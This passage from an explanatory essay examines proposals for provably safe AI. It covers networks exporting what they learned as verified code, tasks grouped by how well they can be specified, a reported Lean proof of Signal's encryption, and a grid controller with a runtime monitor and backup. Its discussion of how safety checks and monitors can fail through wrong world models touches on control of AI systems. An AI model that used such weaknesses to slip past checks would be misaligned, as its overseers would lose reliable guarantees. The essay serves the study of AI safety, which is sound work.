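In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using the most powerful networks only to learn. The networks would then write what they had learned as ordinary code with a proof, and people would deploy that code. Tegmark says that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, nobody would put him in the rocket to steer it. People would ask him to write the method down, and then they would verify it.

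Tegmark and Omohundro expect that replacing a trained neural network with ordinary code won't reduce performance. Neural networks learn well because training can improve billions of numbers in small steps, which it can't do with the text of a program. Once training ends, the network is just one way of doing a calculation, and ordinary code could do the same calculation as efficiently.

That is true, but it doesn't make the code easier to verify. Anyone can write a trained network as a very long list of multiplications and additions, which would be as unreadable as the network. Exporting knowledge helps only if a shorter set of rules gives similar results. Such rules exist for rocket guidance, but nobody knows whether they exist for translating a novel or recognising a face.

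Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can export a larger share of their knowledge. He points out that cats can't write code, while people can write down a modest part of what they know. He and Omohundro acknowledge in their paper that a system may need to be an AGI before it can do this well, which could be too late for a method meant to keep AGI safe. They suggest having a second AI extract the rules from the first one's network. They also propose a benchmark in which researchers train networks on known algorithms, such as sorting, and test whether an AI can recover them. This would be a fair start, but success would show only that AI can recover short rules where they are known to exist.

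The vericoding results that Tegmark cites in his talk measure how well models write programs from specifications that people supplied. Translation, by contrast, would still have no complete specification after a network had exported its skill as a program. People might be able to read the program, which would be a real gain, but they would have no precise standard of good translation to verify it against.

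### Three groups of tasks

The two sides disagree much less when they discuss the same task. The table sorts tasks by how precisely people can say what they want.

| Tasks | Source of the specification | What the world model has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, compilers, encryption, access rules | A definition or written standard | Processors and other software |
| Vehicles, power grids, medical devices | Engineering limits, such as a maximum load | A machine and its surroundings |
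| Advice, persuasion, medicine, policy | People's judgement, on which they often disagree | Bodies, minds and societies |

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported proofs about Signal's encryption. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team verified the compiled instructions that a phone's processor runs, not just the source code. Agents using Gemini 4 Carbon first described the processor's instructions and the behaviour of Linux programs in Lean. They wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million more to show that the compiled instructions match the specification. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

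The critics' objections are weak here. The world model covers a processor and an operating system, which engineers designed and documented. Nobody needed a proof about Gemini, and the verified program is the one Signal already uses, so it loses no performance. When the team tried to verify older versions, the proofs failed because of security flaws that Signal had since fixed, which suggests that the specification was strict enough to be useful.

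The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that the four-week project covered only parts of the protocol, although Tom's Hardware calls the proof complete. The Indian Express also quotes Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind, who says there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software. Proofs about encryption also don't protect users who show their messages to the wrong person.

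Suppose a transformer on a power grid can supply 100 kilowatts to a street where 40 households each have an electric car that charges at 7 kilowatts. If, according to the world model, the households' other demand never exceeds 60 kilowatts, 40 kilowatts remain for charging, enough for five cars. A learned controller can schedule the charging, and a checker rejects any schedule that charges more than five cars at once.

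On an unusually cold evening, heat pumps raise the other demand to 80 kilowatts. Five charging cars bring the total to 115, and the transformer overloads even though the plan passed its check. Critics predict this kind of failure, in which a valid proof relies on a wrong model. A monitor that measures demand and stops all charging when it passes 60 kilowatts can prevent this. Ammann describes systems of this type, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The guarantee then depends on the weaker assumptions that the other demand stays below 100 kilowatts and that the monitor and the switch work quickly enough.

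Hatfield-Dodds is right that the world model needs evidence from outside the proof, but here engineers can collect it with a meter. His point about competition matters less, because the learned controller still makes the difficult choices and the explicit software only limits them. A guarantee could even help learned controllers compete for use by grid operators. The University of Oxford reports that the lack of safety guarantees has kept operators from adopting them.

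Dalrymple and colleagues include an AI doctor among their more ambitious examples. Its specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model describes the human body and the patient's surroundings. This specification states a goal but gives no way to check whether the AI has met it. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem when they discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the AI believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

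A checker can still enforce some of the task's requirements. The usual limit for paracetamol is 4 grams a day for an adult. If a model recommends 1 gram every four hours, which adds up to 6 grams a day, a simple program can reject the plan. Rules like this prevent some serious mistakes, but they don't cover the doctor's main work, such as deciding whether a headache needs a painkiller or a brain scan.

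Persuasion is harder still, because a text can mislead without saying anything false. An advertisement might truthfully say that 90% of patients improved on a drug and leave out that 90% also improved on a sugar pill. A checker that compared each sentence with the trial's results would accept it. In public policy, a proof could show that a tax plan stays within its budget under a given economic model, but not who ought to pay. Ammann wants research on how people with different interests could agree on specifications, which is as much a political task as a technical one.

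Competition also discourages the use of proofs in this group. A medical chatbot restricted to statements it could prove would have little to tell most patients, and they could easily ask an unrestricted model instead.
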